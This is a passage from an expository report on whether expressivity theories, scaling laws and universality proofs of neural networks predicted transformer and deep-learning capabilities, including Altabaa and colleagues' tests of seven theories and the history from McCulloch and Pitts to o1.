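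A trained model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Claude 3 Opus did this when it worked out the rules of a Turing machine from samples of the machine's tape. In terms of the finite-class bound, pretraining has narrowed the candidates to those the model treats as plausible. If a million rules are plausible and each wrong one fails on half of all inputs, 27 examples are enough to identify the right one with 99% confidence. A learner that had to consider every function its weights can represent would need far more.

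Bounds for learning from scratch can therefore greatly overstate how much data and computation a pretrained model needs to gain a new dangerous capability. A model that already writes and debugs software well may need little extra training to find security flaws. Pretraining helps much less when an ability depends on knowledge that is missing from the training data, such as unpublished laboratory technique.

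### Deriving scaling laws from text

Developers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, to estimate how much data they need. These formulas relate a model's average loss to the amount of data, the number of weights or the amount of computation. The loss typically falls towards a floor as a power law, so each tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above that floor. Until recently, no theory could predict that fraction for language models trained on real text.

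Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive it from two properties of the text.

1. Tokens that are further apart are less closely related. The strength of the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−β).
2. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about P^(−1/2), which hide any weaker real ones. The model can therefore use context only up to a length of about P^(1/(2β)).
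3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ).
4. Substituting the usable length from step 2 for n shows that the excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | Extra data needed to halve the excess loss |
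|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | about 40 times |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | about 140 times |

The predictions agreed well with the learning curves of small transformers trained from scratch. The test is not fully independent, because the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained models, though several other kinds of model gave consistent values. It also covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models use hundreds of thousands. The derivation assumes that the network quickly learns to use all the available context, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks. They also note that a different architecture learns faster than predicted on some artificial data, so the exponent is not a limit on every learner.

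The theory predicts the average loss and the loss at each context length, but not particular abilities. Finzi and colleagues note that models get better at most individual tasks as their loss falls, so the average indicates whether abilities are generally improving. But a rare ability can have almost no effect on the average. If an ability matters for one token in a million, and a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 1% to predicting them perfectly, its average loss of about 2 falls by less than 0.000005.

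Other theories do explain the loss curve in terms of separate abilities. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns many distinct skills, some of which appear in the data far more often than others. Each skill may be learned suddenly, as in sparse parity, but the average loss over all of them falls smoothly. As Cagnetta and colleagues report, Nam and colleagues proved this in 2024 for a mixture of sparse parity tasks. Power laws also appear in artificial settings without such a spread of frequencies, so a smooth curve doesn't confirm the theory. If it is right, a model should learn a skill that appears in one document in a million and takes a thousand examples to learn after about a billion documents. Predicting when a model will learn a real ability this way would require knowing both how often the ability appears in the data and how many examples it takes to learn.

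## How well do the theories predict tested models?

Theories of expressivity make claims about particular tasks, so they are easier to check than scaling laws, which predict a model's average loss. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of trained models on 19 tasks, such as adding binary numbers and determining whether two points in a graph are connected. Where nobody had worked out what a theory implies for a task, the paper supplies a proof.

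### Seven theories

All seven theories are about a single forward pass. Six classify tasks by whether an idealized device can solve them at every input length, and the seventh is about learning.

- The star-free theory assumes that each attention head looks at exactly one position, which lets a transformer follow the order of events but not count in cycles, as parity requires.
- AC0 and TC0 each label a task easy if it belongs to the circuit class of that name, and only TC0 has gates that can count.
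- C-RASP is a small programming language in which each position can count how many positions so far meet a condition, and can add, subtract and compare such counts.
- MPC (massively parallel computation) treats positions as machines with little memory that exchange messages, and a task is easy if a constant number of rounds is enough.
- BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) cuts the input in two, and a task is easy if the second part, a fixed-size summary of the first part and a fixed number of its tokens always determine the answer.
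- The sensitivity theory labels a task hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length.

A C-RASP program can check whether brackets are balanced by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. A string is balanced if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. The string `())(` has equal totals, but it fails at the third bracket, where there have been two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. A transformer can do each count with an attention head that gives all positions so far the same weight. Real attention can also look up an item by its content, which C-RASP cannot do.

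"Easy" means different things in different theories. Every C-RASP program translates into a transformer, so if a task is easy for C-RASP, a transformer with the right weights can solve it. AC0 and TC0 are only upper bounds on what transformers can compute, so calling a task "easy" there means only that the theorem does not rule it out.

### Training from scratch

In the first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers with 4 layers, 4 attention heads and a width of 256. Input sizes ranged from 8 to 256 and training sets from 256 to 65,536 examples, with five random seeds for each combination. They rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scores 0% and a perfect model scores 100%. The threshold for success was a rescaled score of 90%, which equals 95% accuracy on a yes-or-no task with balanced answers. A task counted as easy if at least one run reached that threshold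 at input size 256.

Eight tasks turned out to be easy and 11 hard. The table lists the two kinds of prediction separately, and its last row shows a rule that ignores the task.

| Theory | Labeled easy | Of these, learned | Labeled hard | Of these, not learned | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 7 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 16 of 19 |
| Star-free | 8 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 15 of 19 |
| AC0 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 12 of 19 |
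| BAPO | 13 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 12 of 19 |
| TC0 | 17 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 of 19 |
| MPC | 17 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 of 19 |
| Sensitivity | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 9 |
| Always "hard" | 0 | 0 | 19 | 11 | 11 of 19 |

TC0 and MPC did slightly worse than the rule that labels every task hard, and AC0 and BAPO beat it by one task. Only C-RASP and the star-free theory were clearly better.

Altabaa and colleagues conclude that predictions of hardness are much more accurate than predictions of easiness. Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" labels were correct (85%), compared with 47 of 83 "easy" labels (57%). But most of the tasks were hard, so labels assigned at random would have been correct about 57% of the time for "hard" and 43% for "easy". That accounts for half of the 28-point gap. The other half depends on a small number of tasks, since 12 of the 34 correct "hard" labels concern two tasks, directed and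 undirected graph reachability, which six theories predict to be hard.

The transformers did not learn nine tasks that TC0 permits. These are not false predictions, because TC0 is a loose upper bound and should be expected to permit tasks that transformers don't learn. The two definite predictions from TC0, that reachability is hard in directed and in undirected graphs, both held up, although they rest on unproved conjectures. A forecaster can therefore take TC0 seriously when it rules a task out, but should conclude almost nothing when it doesn't.

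The label "hard" is also provisional, because better training can turn a failure into a success. For example, one task lists the connections in a graph and then asks whether a particular connection is among them. Transformers failed when trained only on the final answer. In a second version, Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and labeled every connection as a match or not. Transformers then learned the task at every size, including the largest, except one. If the table used this version, C-RASP would drop to 15 correct predictions and the star-free theory to 14, while AC0 and BAPO would rise to 13. Transformers might also learn binary addition with more data, since their accuracy was still improving as data was added.

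### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The star-free theory, AC0 and C-RASP all correctly predict that parity is hard, but the limits they describe can't explain why these transformers failed. Those limits apply to strings of unlimited length, and training failed even on 8-bit strings. There are only 256 such strings, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each one about 256 times. One attention head can average the bits, which gives the number of ones, and a small feed-forward network can store the right answer for each of the nine possible counts. Yet the five trained networks got only 50% to 59% of their training examples right.

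The obstacle was therefore training. Altabaa and colleagues think the sensitivity theory comes closest to the cause, because it predicts that the weights for parity are hard to find. But the theory doesn't fully explain the failure at 8 bits, since Hahn and Rofin got some transformers to learn parity at 25 bits. Each run in the new experiment lasted only 2,048 steps, so longer training might have helped.

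Even when a theory correctly predicts that a model will fail, the reason for the failure matters to a forecaster, because a change of method can remove an obstacle in training. For example, training on intermediate steps removes the obstacle to learning parity.

### Longer inputs than in training

Length generalization means solving longer instances of a task than any in training. It is a closer test of expressivity theories, which concern whether one network can handle every length. A model should succeed if it has learned the general method, but it will fail if it has only memorized short cases.

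Altabaa and colleagues trained models on problem sizes from 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They combined three model sizes with nine ways of encoding positions, and trained each of the 27 designs with five seeds. They counted a task as easy if a single trained model stayed above the threshold at every problem size. C-RASP was right on 13 of the 16 tasks they could compare. The star-free theory was right on 10, the same as always answering "hard", and AC0, TC0, MPC and BAPO were each right on 8. The sensitivity theory was right on 5 of the 6 tasks it covers.

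*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains C-RASP's success by pointing out that transformers can represent tasks outside an extended version of C-RASP, but need larger networks or larger weights to do so at greater lengths. If training favors simple solutions, it will find one for these tasks that fits the training lengths and fails beyond them. C-RASP is a theory of expressivity, but it is also informative about learning because it describes tasks for which one fixed solution works at all lengths.

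The formal guarantee behind this is weaker than the test results. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), it assumes an idealized learning model. In Altabaa and colleagues' version, the learner always picks the simplest transformer that fits every input up to some length, which gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that the theory had given no bound on how many examples this takes. It gives the example of the parity of k positions. C-RASP can express this task, but transformers failed to generalize on it in earlier experiments, even for small k, possibly because they would need an astronomically large number of examples. Altabaa and colleagues found models that generalized on the parity of two fixed positions, so the choice of design probably matters too.

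One of C-RASP's three errors reflects a real gap in the theory. In 1-hop induction, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. For the sequence c a d b a, the answer is d. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP cannot express this task, yet 5 of the 27 designs learned it and generalized to size 256. The task matters because language models probably rely on this operation when they learn from examples in a prompt.

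The gap is also large in theory. One ordinary attention head can retrieve the right one of a million labeled items using vectors of 22 numbers. A C-RASP program needs on the order of 50,000 counting operations to do the same, ignoring constants. Attention is for retrieving items by content, so a theory without content-based retrieval will underestimate transformers on any task that depends on looking things up.

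The bracket tasks show how much a result can depend on the model's design. The task with one type of bracket and unlimited nesting counted as hard in the first experiment, where all the models used the same position codes and succeeded only up to size 64. It counted as easy in the second experiment only because one run out of 135 generalized to size 256. That run used no position codes, as in the C-RASP solution. So training can find such a solution, but a developer who tried a few designs would probably have missed it.

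### Why other studies reached different verdicts

The earlier *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) tested a much older theory, the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks tasks by the memory they need. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of internal states, context-free tasks need a stack, and context-sensitive tasks need a tape about as long as the input. Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, with input lengths up to 40 in training and up to 500 in testing, and required 90% accuracy.

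The hierarchy predicted results fairly well for recurrent networks but was nearly useless for transformers. Plain recurrent networks solved all four regular tasks and nothing above them. Those with a stack also solved three of the four context-free tasks, and those with a tape also solved four of the seven context-sensitive ones. Transformers passed only two tasks, one at the lowest level of the hierarchy and one at the highest, and failed on parity, which is at the lowest level.

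Delétang and colleagues suggested that the failures might imply hard limits on what larger models and more data could achieve. But they suspected that the failures were caused by the position codes, which take on unfamiliar values when the input gets longer. Their transformers scored 54% on binary addition, but Altabaa and colleagues note that researchers have since had success on that task with better position codes. The low score therefore did not reflect a limit of transformers in general.

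In contrast, Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, reported that their experiments matched their theory perfectly. They proved that transformers with a fixed number of bits per number and no position codes can recognize a pattern if and only if a machine with a finite number of states can check it without ever returning to a state it has left. They then trained such transformers on 12 patterns, with lengths up to 40, and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. On each of the five patterns that the theory allows, at least one run reached 100% accuracy. On the other seven, the best runs reached between 52% and 90%.

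The theory and the experiment agree so closely partly because they describe the same unusual transformer, which could recognize strings that start with b but not strings that end with b. Transformers with position codes can do better. Delétang and colleagues' transformers scored 96% on a task that amounts to comparing the first symbol with the last. Altabaa and colleagues applied every theory to the same trained models, whether or not the models met its assumptions.

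The tests also differed in their tasks, amount of training and standard for success. Li and Cotterell used only simple strings of symbols, with patterns chosen to be close to the boundaries between classes, while the 19 tasks include graphs and retrieval. They trained each model on about 450 times as many examples, counting repeats, as Altabaa and colleagues did in their test of length generalization. Li and Cotterell also required 100% accuracy. One of their seven failures reached 90.0%, which would have counted as a success under Delétang and colleagues' threshold, and the theory's prediction would then have been wrong.

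Li and Cotterell's result has the same weakness as the correct predictions about parity. In their theory, the limit arises because attention weights round to zero on long inputs, but they note that their test strings were too short for this to happen. The transformers still failed on the predicted tasks, so something about training must be the cause here too.

A larger test favors C-RASP over Li and Cotterell's theory. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found a fast way to decide whether C-RASP can express a regular pattern. They trained transformers without position codes on 125 patterns, using inputs of length up to 50. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on patterns within C-RASP, but collapsed soon after length 50 on the others. C-RASP includes everything Li and Cotterell's theory allows,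 as well as other patterns such as brackets nested to a fixed depth.

Li and Cotterell's transformers failed on such brackets, and those of Altabaa and colleagues learned them but did not generalize to longer strings. The training signal may explain part of the conflict. Li and Cotterell's models had to accept or reject a whole string, while Yang and colleagues trained theirs to report the checking machine's state after every symbol, which is much more informative. Yang and colleagues also searched through many designs for each pattern, tried up to 1,000 random starting points, and plotted the best successful run. Their result shows what training can find with a lot of help, but not what it usually finds.

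### Pretrained language models

The third experiment by Altabaa and colleagues tested five commercial and open models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples. The researchers turned reasoning off so that the models could not write out intermediate steps. A task counted as easy if at least one model reached the threshold at size 128.

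The models passed only 2 of the 17 tasks they attempted, so predicting "hard" for every task would have been right 15 times, more often than any theory was. C-RASP was right on 12 tasks, the star-free theory on 11, AC0 and BAPO on 8 each, and TC0 and MPC on 4 each. The sensitivity theory was right on 2 of the 7 tasks it covers.

The language models failed to determine whether at least half of 128 bits were ones, or to identify the symbol at a given position, although the small transformers had learned both tasks at size 256. Since a four-layer network can do these tasks, a lack of expressivity probably doesn't explain the failures. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that how text is split into tokens, the training data and the training methods all contribute. The small networks were also trained on thousands of examples of a single task, while the language models were given three.

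When Altabaa and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same prompts with reasoning set to medium, it solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity and both reachability tasks, which it had failed without reasoning. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition, and one version of a task that combines the bits at three given positions. The bracket failures probably had to do with the answer format, which required a list of every legal next symbol after each bracket. In binary addition, GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of its answers, depending on the format, and these counted as wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some middle sizes, but the task would still have counted as hard.

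A forecaster who relied on the six theories that label reachability hard would have been right about GPT-5 with reasoning off but wrong about it with reasoning on. The wrong forecast doesn't refute any of the theories, because none of them covers a model that writes out its steps.

### From toy tasks to dangerous capabilities

Some real work contains tasks like these. To find a security flaw, an analyst may have to determine whether data from an attacker can reach a sensitive function in a program, which is a reachability problem on a graph of the program's parts. A single forward pass probably can't do this for arbitrarily large programs, but an AI system can take notes or run an existing analysis tool. It can also recover from mistakes that would count as failures in these experiments, by testing whether a suspected flaw is real and trying again if it isn't.

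The 19 tasks leave out most of what makes an attack difficult, such as knowing how real software behaves, choosing a promising target and recovering when a plan goes wrong. Nobody has defined these skills precisely enough to ask whether C-RASP can express them, so the theories make no predictions about them. Success on the toy tasks would not be a warning sign either, since a short conventional program can solve every one of them at these sizes.

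## Did universality proofs give notice of later capabilities?

Researchers have been proving universality results about neural networks since 1943, so there has been enough time to see what capabilities followed. A proof gives little warning of a capability merely by coming before it. A useful warning would also include a date, a resource requirement such as network size, or a mechanism that developers later used.

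### From threshold neurons to image recognition

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that networks of simple model neurons can compute any expression of propositional logic. Each neuron works like a threshold gate. With two inputs, a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR, while an inhibiting input gives NOT.

Matching capabilities arrived sooner when engineers set the connections by hand than when networks had to learn them. In 1945 John von Neumann used these model neurons to describe the logic of a stored-program computer, and engineers have wired up logic by hand ever since. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron learned simple classifications in 1958, but learning networks could not reliably recognize everyday objects in photographs until 2012. The proof shows how to build logic but gives no procedure for finding connections from examples.

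The universal approximation theorem of 1989 extended the result to continuous functions, again without a training procedure. Neural networks then fell out of favor for about two decades. Many researchers preferred kernel machines, which classify a new example by comparing it with stored ones. Kernel machines can also approximate any function, so universality gave neural networks no advantage over their main rival. Some researchers treated the universality of kernel machines as a reason not to bother with anything else, including deep networks. Bengio and LeCun (2007) label this attitude "denial" in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*.

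The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with a network of 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs. Their entry's top five guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In *Deep Learning*, a critical review of the field, Marcus credits papers like theirs with reviving interest in a previously unpopular approach.

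In the January 2015 guest post *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, Sutskever says neural networks had failed earlier because computers were slow, datasets were small, and nobody knew how to train deep networks. The 1989 theorem addresses none of these problems. It also draws attention to the wrong design, a network with a single hidden layer, when the 2012 network had seven. In the comments under the post, Sutskever dismisses the theorem because it needs exponential resources.

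### Recurrent networks that could run any program

Siegelmann and Sontag's proof that recurrent networks are Turing complete appeared in 1992, with a full journal version in 1995. It showed that suitable weights exist for any algorithm, but researchers struggled to train networks to carry out even simple ones. In 2014 Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka introduced the Neural Turing Machine, a network that learns to read from and write to a separate memory. They trained it to copy sequences of up to 20 items, and it then copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. At 120 items it duplicated one, which pushed all the later ones out of place. An ordinary recurrent network's copies got worse soon after 20 items.

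Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, explain that researchers added such memories because Turing completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice. By Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem, the memory adds nothing to what recurrent networks can compute in principle, so its benefit must have been in training. Progress remained narrow even so. According to Pérez and colleagues, the first network to learn decimal multiplication from examples alone came in 2018 and used another architecture, the Neural GPU. Neither the networks with added memory nor the Neural GPU used Siegelmann and Sontag's mechanism, which stores a tape in the digits of a number.

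### Why depth should help

Results about circuits gave more specific guidance than universality proofs did. Bengio and LeCun cited the circuit results to argue that the field should work on deep networks, at a time when most neural network research used a single hidden layer.

One of Bengio and LeCun's examples is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. For 32 bits, a circuit with one layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate needs an AND gate for each odd-parity string, or 2³¹ (over 2 billion) in total. A tree of XOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs differ, computes parity with 31 gates in five levels. They also cite Håstad, who showed in the 1980s that for every depth k, there are functions that small circuits of depth k + 1 can compute but circuits of depth k can't without exponentially many gates.

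But Håstad's proof is about AND, OR and NOT gates, and the units of a neural network behave more like threshold gates. Bengio and LeCun themselves note that threshold gates need only a few layers and few gates for parity. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) proved that depth saves exponentially many units in ordinary neural networks, but it came three years after the ImageNet result. In its main example, the deep network has 2k layers and a number of units proportional to k. A two-layer network needs at least 2^((k−3)/2 − 1) units to come close to the same error, which is over 500,000 when k is 43.

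Depth has this effect because layers can fold their input. Consider the function

T(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2)

As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Feeding the output into T again gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number of peaks. After 20 applications, the graph is a zigzag with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 straight pieces, and the network uses 40 units. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so the same zigzag requires 1,048,575 units.

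Few practical tasks look like a zigzag with a million pieces, so the theorem left open how much depth matters for real data. Ba and Caruana (2013) tested this on speech in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* They trained an ensemble of nine deep networks to recognize the sounds in recordings. They then trained a network with one hidden layer to imitate the ensemble on the same recordings, using the ensemble's scores for all 183 possible labels instead of a single correct label. The three networks in the table each have about 12 million weights.

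| Network | Training target | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | correct labels | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers | correct labels | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer | scores from the deep ensemble | 21.6% |

Good weights for the shallow network existed, but ordinary training had not found them. Ba and Caruana concluded that deep learning's strength may come partly from how well deep networks suit the training methods of the time.

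The result was different for images. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment on small color pictures in ten categories, using a stronger ensemble as the teacher. The students varied in the number of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. With 31.6 million weights, the student with four convolutional layers reached 92.6% accuracy and the student with one reached 87.7%. No student without convolutional layers exceeded 74.3%. A student with two convolutional layers and a million weights reached 87.9%, slightly better than the much larger student with one.

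Depth therefore mattered for images even with an excellent teacher. That doesn't prove that shallow networks lack suitable weights. Urban and colleagues searched carefully for good training settings, but they acknowledge that a failure could mean they hadn't trained the shallow networks well enough.

Of the cases here, Bengio and LeCun's argument has the best claim to have given useful notice. It favored depth in 2007, five years before Krizhevsky and colleagues' breakthrough with a deep network. But the circuit results behind it were already two decades old, and the recent change was in training. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* notes that circuit theory favored depth but that until recently nobody had a clear way to train deep networks. Hinton and colleagues had just found one, which trained a network one layer at a time. Krizhevsky and colleagues did not need that method,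 so the forecast was right about depth but not about how people would train deep networks.

### Ten layers in a tenth of a second

Sutskever's argument for deep networks starts from the brain instead of a theorem.

1. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times per second, so it can fire about ten times in a tenth of a second.
2. People can recognize an object in a tenth of a second.
3. The brain therefore needs only about ten steps for this, with many neurons working in parallel at each step.
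4. If artificial neurons are about as capable as real ones, a large network with ten layers can do the same, given the right weights.

Unlike universal approximation, this argument limits the network's size. The brain isn't exponentially large, so the network doesn't have to be either. Sutskever calls the argument a plausible hypothesis, not a scientific fact. The doubtful step is the last one, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes him for treating artificial and biological neurons as equivalent. Neuroscientists gave this criticism some support in 2021, when they reported that imitating a single neuron from the cortex took an artificial network of five to eight layers. At that rate, ten firings correspond to 50 to 80 layers. That doesn't change the conclusion, since researchers were training image networks with 152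 layers by the end of 2015.

Even if the right weights exist, training still has to find them. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) claim that if good weights exist, for example because humans can do the task very quickly, then training on enough labeled data will find them. In an interview, Sutskever called representability "the primary question" and said that if the answer is yes, the rest is "only a matter of getting the data and training it" (Beyer, 2015, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*).

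The history suggests that training deserved more credit. Sutskever told Beyer that he had seen the argument about slow neurons in a paper from the early 1980s. He may have meant a 1982 paper by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, who reasoned that the brain performs such tasks in about a hundred steps. The argument was available for 30 years before it led to results. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast recorded in 2020, he dates his conviction to 2010, when James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch. After that, he mainly doubted whether there would be enough computing power, until Krizhevsky wrote very fast software for training image networks on graphics processors.

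Some of Sutskever's own results show that training may fail to find a solution that a network can represent. His translation network improved from 25.9 to 30.6 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, when he and his colleagues reversed the word order of the source sentences. Reversal adds no information, but it makes training easier by putting the first words of the source next to the first words of the translation. He also found it easy to train a small network to sort ten 6-bit numbers. When he trained networks to compute parity, he succeeded with 25 and 29 bits but never with 31, although small networks can represent solutions to both tasks.

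In the 2015 post, Sutskever concedes that nobody can predict in advance whether a deep network will solve a given problem, although one often can if a similar problem has already been solved. A forecaster who accepts this should look for similar problems that networks have already learned, since proving that a network can represent a solution won't settle whether it will learn one. Judgments about training can also go out of date. Lecture slides that Guerzhoy (2016) credits to Sutskever in *Overview* describe Python as powerful but not learnable, on the grounds that no learning algorithm could turn inputs and outputs into Python code. Language models now routinely write Python, though the language is no more expressive than it was in 2016.

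Sutskever returned to the argument in December 2024, when the NeurIPS conference gave the translation paper an award for lasting influence. One of his old slides claimed that a large ten-layer network can do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. He said he chose ten layers because that was the depth researchers then knew how to train. Another slide concluded that with a big enough dataset and network, "success is guaranteed", and he suggested that, read charitably, this had turned out to be right.

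The prediction was correct for perception, and Sutskever says it motivated his work with Krizhevsky. This is the clearest case of an argument about representability helping to bring about the capability. But his confidence about when to act came from Martens's experiment and Krizhevsky's software.

### From the transformer proof to reasoning models

The closest apparent match between a proof and a later capability involves transformers. In 2019, Pérez and colleagues proved that a transformer that reads back its own outputs is Turing complete. Scratchpads, which let language models write out intermediate results, followed in 2021, then chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 and OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in 2024. All of these rely on intermediate steps, as the proof does.

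But the 2019 paper did not draw attention to those steps. They appear in its definition of acceptance, under which a network accepts a string if it produces an accepting output after any number of earlier outputs. The abstract attributes Turing completeness to "internal dense representations of the data", which in the proof are numbers of unlimited precision, and stresses that no external memory is necessary. A reader in 2019 who wanted to know what made the networks Turing complete would probably have focused on unlimited precision, which later proofs did not require.

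The developers of these methods appear to have started from experiments. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) began with the observation that language models did well on tasks they could do "in one pass" but struggled to add integers or work out what a program would do. Training the models to write intermediate results improved these abilities dramatically. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory. The outputs serve the same purpose in the proof, but this similarity is not evidence that the proof influenced the methods.

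Jason Wei and colleagues at Google developed chain-of-thought prompting from earlier work on written explanations and on learning from examples in a prompt. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM model solved 57% of a standard set of grade-school math problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only the answers. Merrill and Sabharwal's theory of how much written steps add to a transformer's power came later, so it explained a method people already used.

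OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, it solved 74% of the problems on average, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI has published little about where the idea came from, but it lists Wei and Sutskever among o1's foundational contributors. Sutskever had told Beyer in 2015 that models capable of more sequential computation should be more successful "because they are able to express more intricate algorithms". Since Sutskever later helped build o1, his argument from expressivity is more likely than the 2019 proof to have influenced it.

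Even so, he was vague about the mechanism. His example was attention in the interview and the Neural Turing Machine in the January 2015 post. He did not mention models that write out their reasoning in words. No one could have used the 2019 proof to predict a date either, because it applies equally to the small transformers of 2017 and to o1. Developers still needed models that wrote well enough to produce useful reasoning steps, and a way to reward the steps that led to correct answers.

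### Learning from examples in the prompt

A network with fixed weights can learn by storing information from examples in its changing internal values. Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell proved in 1990 that recurrent networks with fixed weights can imitate most of the learning algorithms then in use, including those that adjust weights.

In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Conwell showed that training can find such a network. They trained a recurrent network with about 5,000 weights on many different quadratic functions of two variables. At each step the network received a new point and the correct value for the previous one, and had to predict the new point's value. After the researchers froze its weights, the network could approximate a new quadratic function after about 30 examples. Because Conwell worked on both projects, this is the most direct link in the record between a universality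 proof and an experiment.

The capability arrived on a large scale with GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020. It was trained only to predict text, yet it could learn many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI noted the resemblance to the 2001 experiment in its paper, but Hochreiter and colleagues had deliberately trained their network to learn from examples. Neither their experiment nor the 1990 proof gave any reason to expect that predicting ordinary text would be enough to produce this ability, or that it would become broadly useful at around GPT-3's size.

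The proof that networks with fixed weights can learn had been available for decades, but many experts changed their minds only when they saw large language models do it. At a panel held by CBMM, a research center at MIT, one speaker recalled that people used to compare how much an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network could learn from a little data, and concluded that brains were more efficient. He said large language models had undermined that argument by learning from a few examples.

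### The lags side by side

The table gives the time from each proof or argument to a later capability that matches it.

| Proof or argument | Later capability | Lag in years | What it indicated in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold neurons compute any logic (1943) | Object recognition (2012) | 69 | How to build logic by hand |
| The brain recognizes objects in few steps (1982) | Object recognition (2012) | 30 | A rough number of layers |
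| Depth saves gates in circuits (1986) | Object recognition (2012) | 26 | Depth as a resource |
| Universal approximation (1989) | Object recognition (2012) | 23 | None of the three |
| Networks with fixed weights can learn (1990) | GPT-3 (2020) | 30 | Internal values as memory |
| Recurrent networks are Turing complete (1992) | Neural Turing Machine (2014) | 22 | A mechanism that trained networks did not use |
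| Transformers are Turing complete (2019) | Scratchpads (2021), o1 (2024) | 2 and 5 | Repeated outputs, without emphasis |

None of the proofs included a date for later capabilities. The 2012 breakthrough alone appears with four different lags, from 23 to 69 years, so an average would be meaningless. The lags also depend on which milestone is chosen. For example, counting the 2001 experiment instead of GPT-3 would cut the lag from 30 years to 11.

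The list also favors the theory because it contains only proofs and arguments that people now remember, often because something came of them. For example, Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* reprints an old interview with Sutskever because he turned out to be so right. Few people reprint interviews with researchers who were equally confident about approaches that failed. Kernel machines can also approximate any function, yet they did not produce the breakthrough. The paper by Pérez and colleagues proves that both the transformer and the Neural GPU are Turing complete, but few people now use the Neural GPU.

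## What became of proofs that AI would fall short?

Proofs of what networks can't do have a track record too. It begins in 1969 with *Perceptrons*, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about the learning machines that Rosenblatt had introduced a decade earlier. The book's theorems are still true, but they don't apply to the networks that later succeeded.

### Perceptrons

The perceptrons in the book classify black-and-white pictures in two stages. First, each of several fixed detectors checks some of the points and outputs 0 or 1. The perceptron then multiplies each output by a learned weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold t.

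If each detector depends on only one point, the machine can't compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two points is black. When both points are white, the sum is 0, so t must be at least 0. When one point is black, the sum is w₁ or w₂, so both weights must exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the machine wrongly outputs "yes" when both points are black.

XOR is parity for two bits. For n bits, Minsky and Papert's argument runs as follows.

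1. Suppose a perceptron computes parity with detectors that each look at no more than k bits.
2. Rearranging the bits doesn't change their parity, so the average of the perceptron's sums over all rearrangements still gives the right answer.
3. This average depends only on m, the number of ones, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
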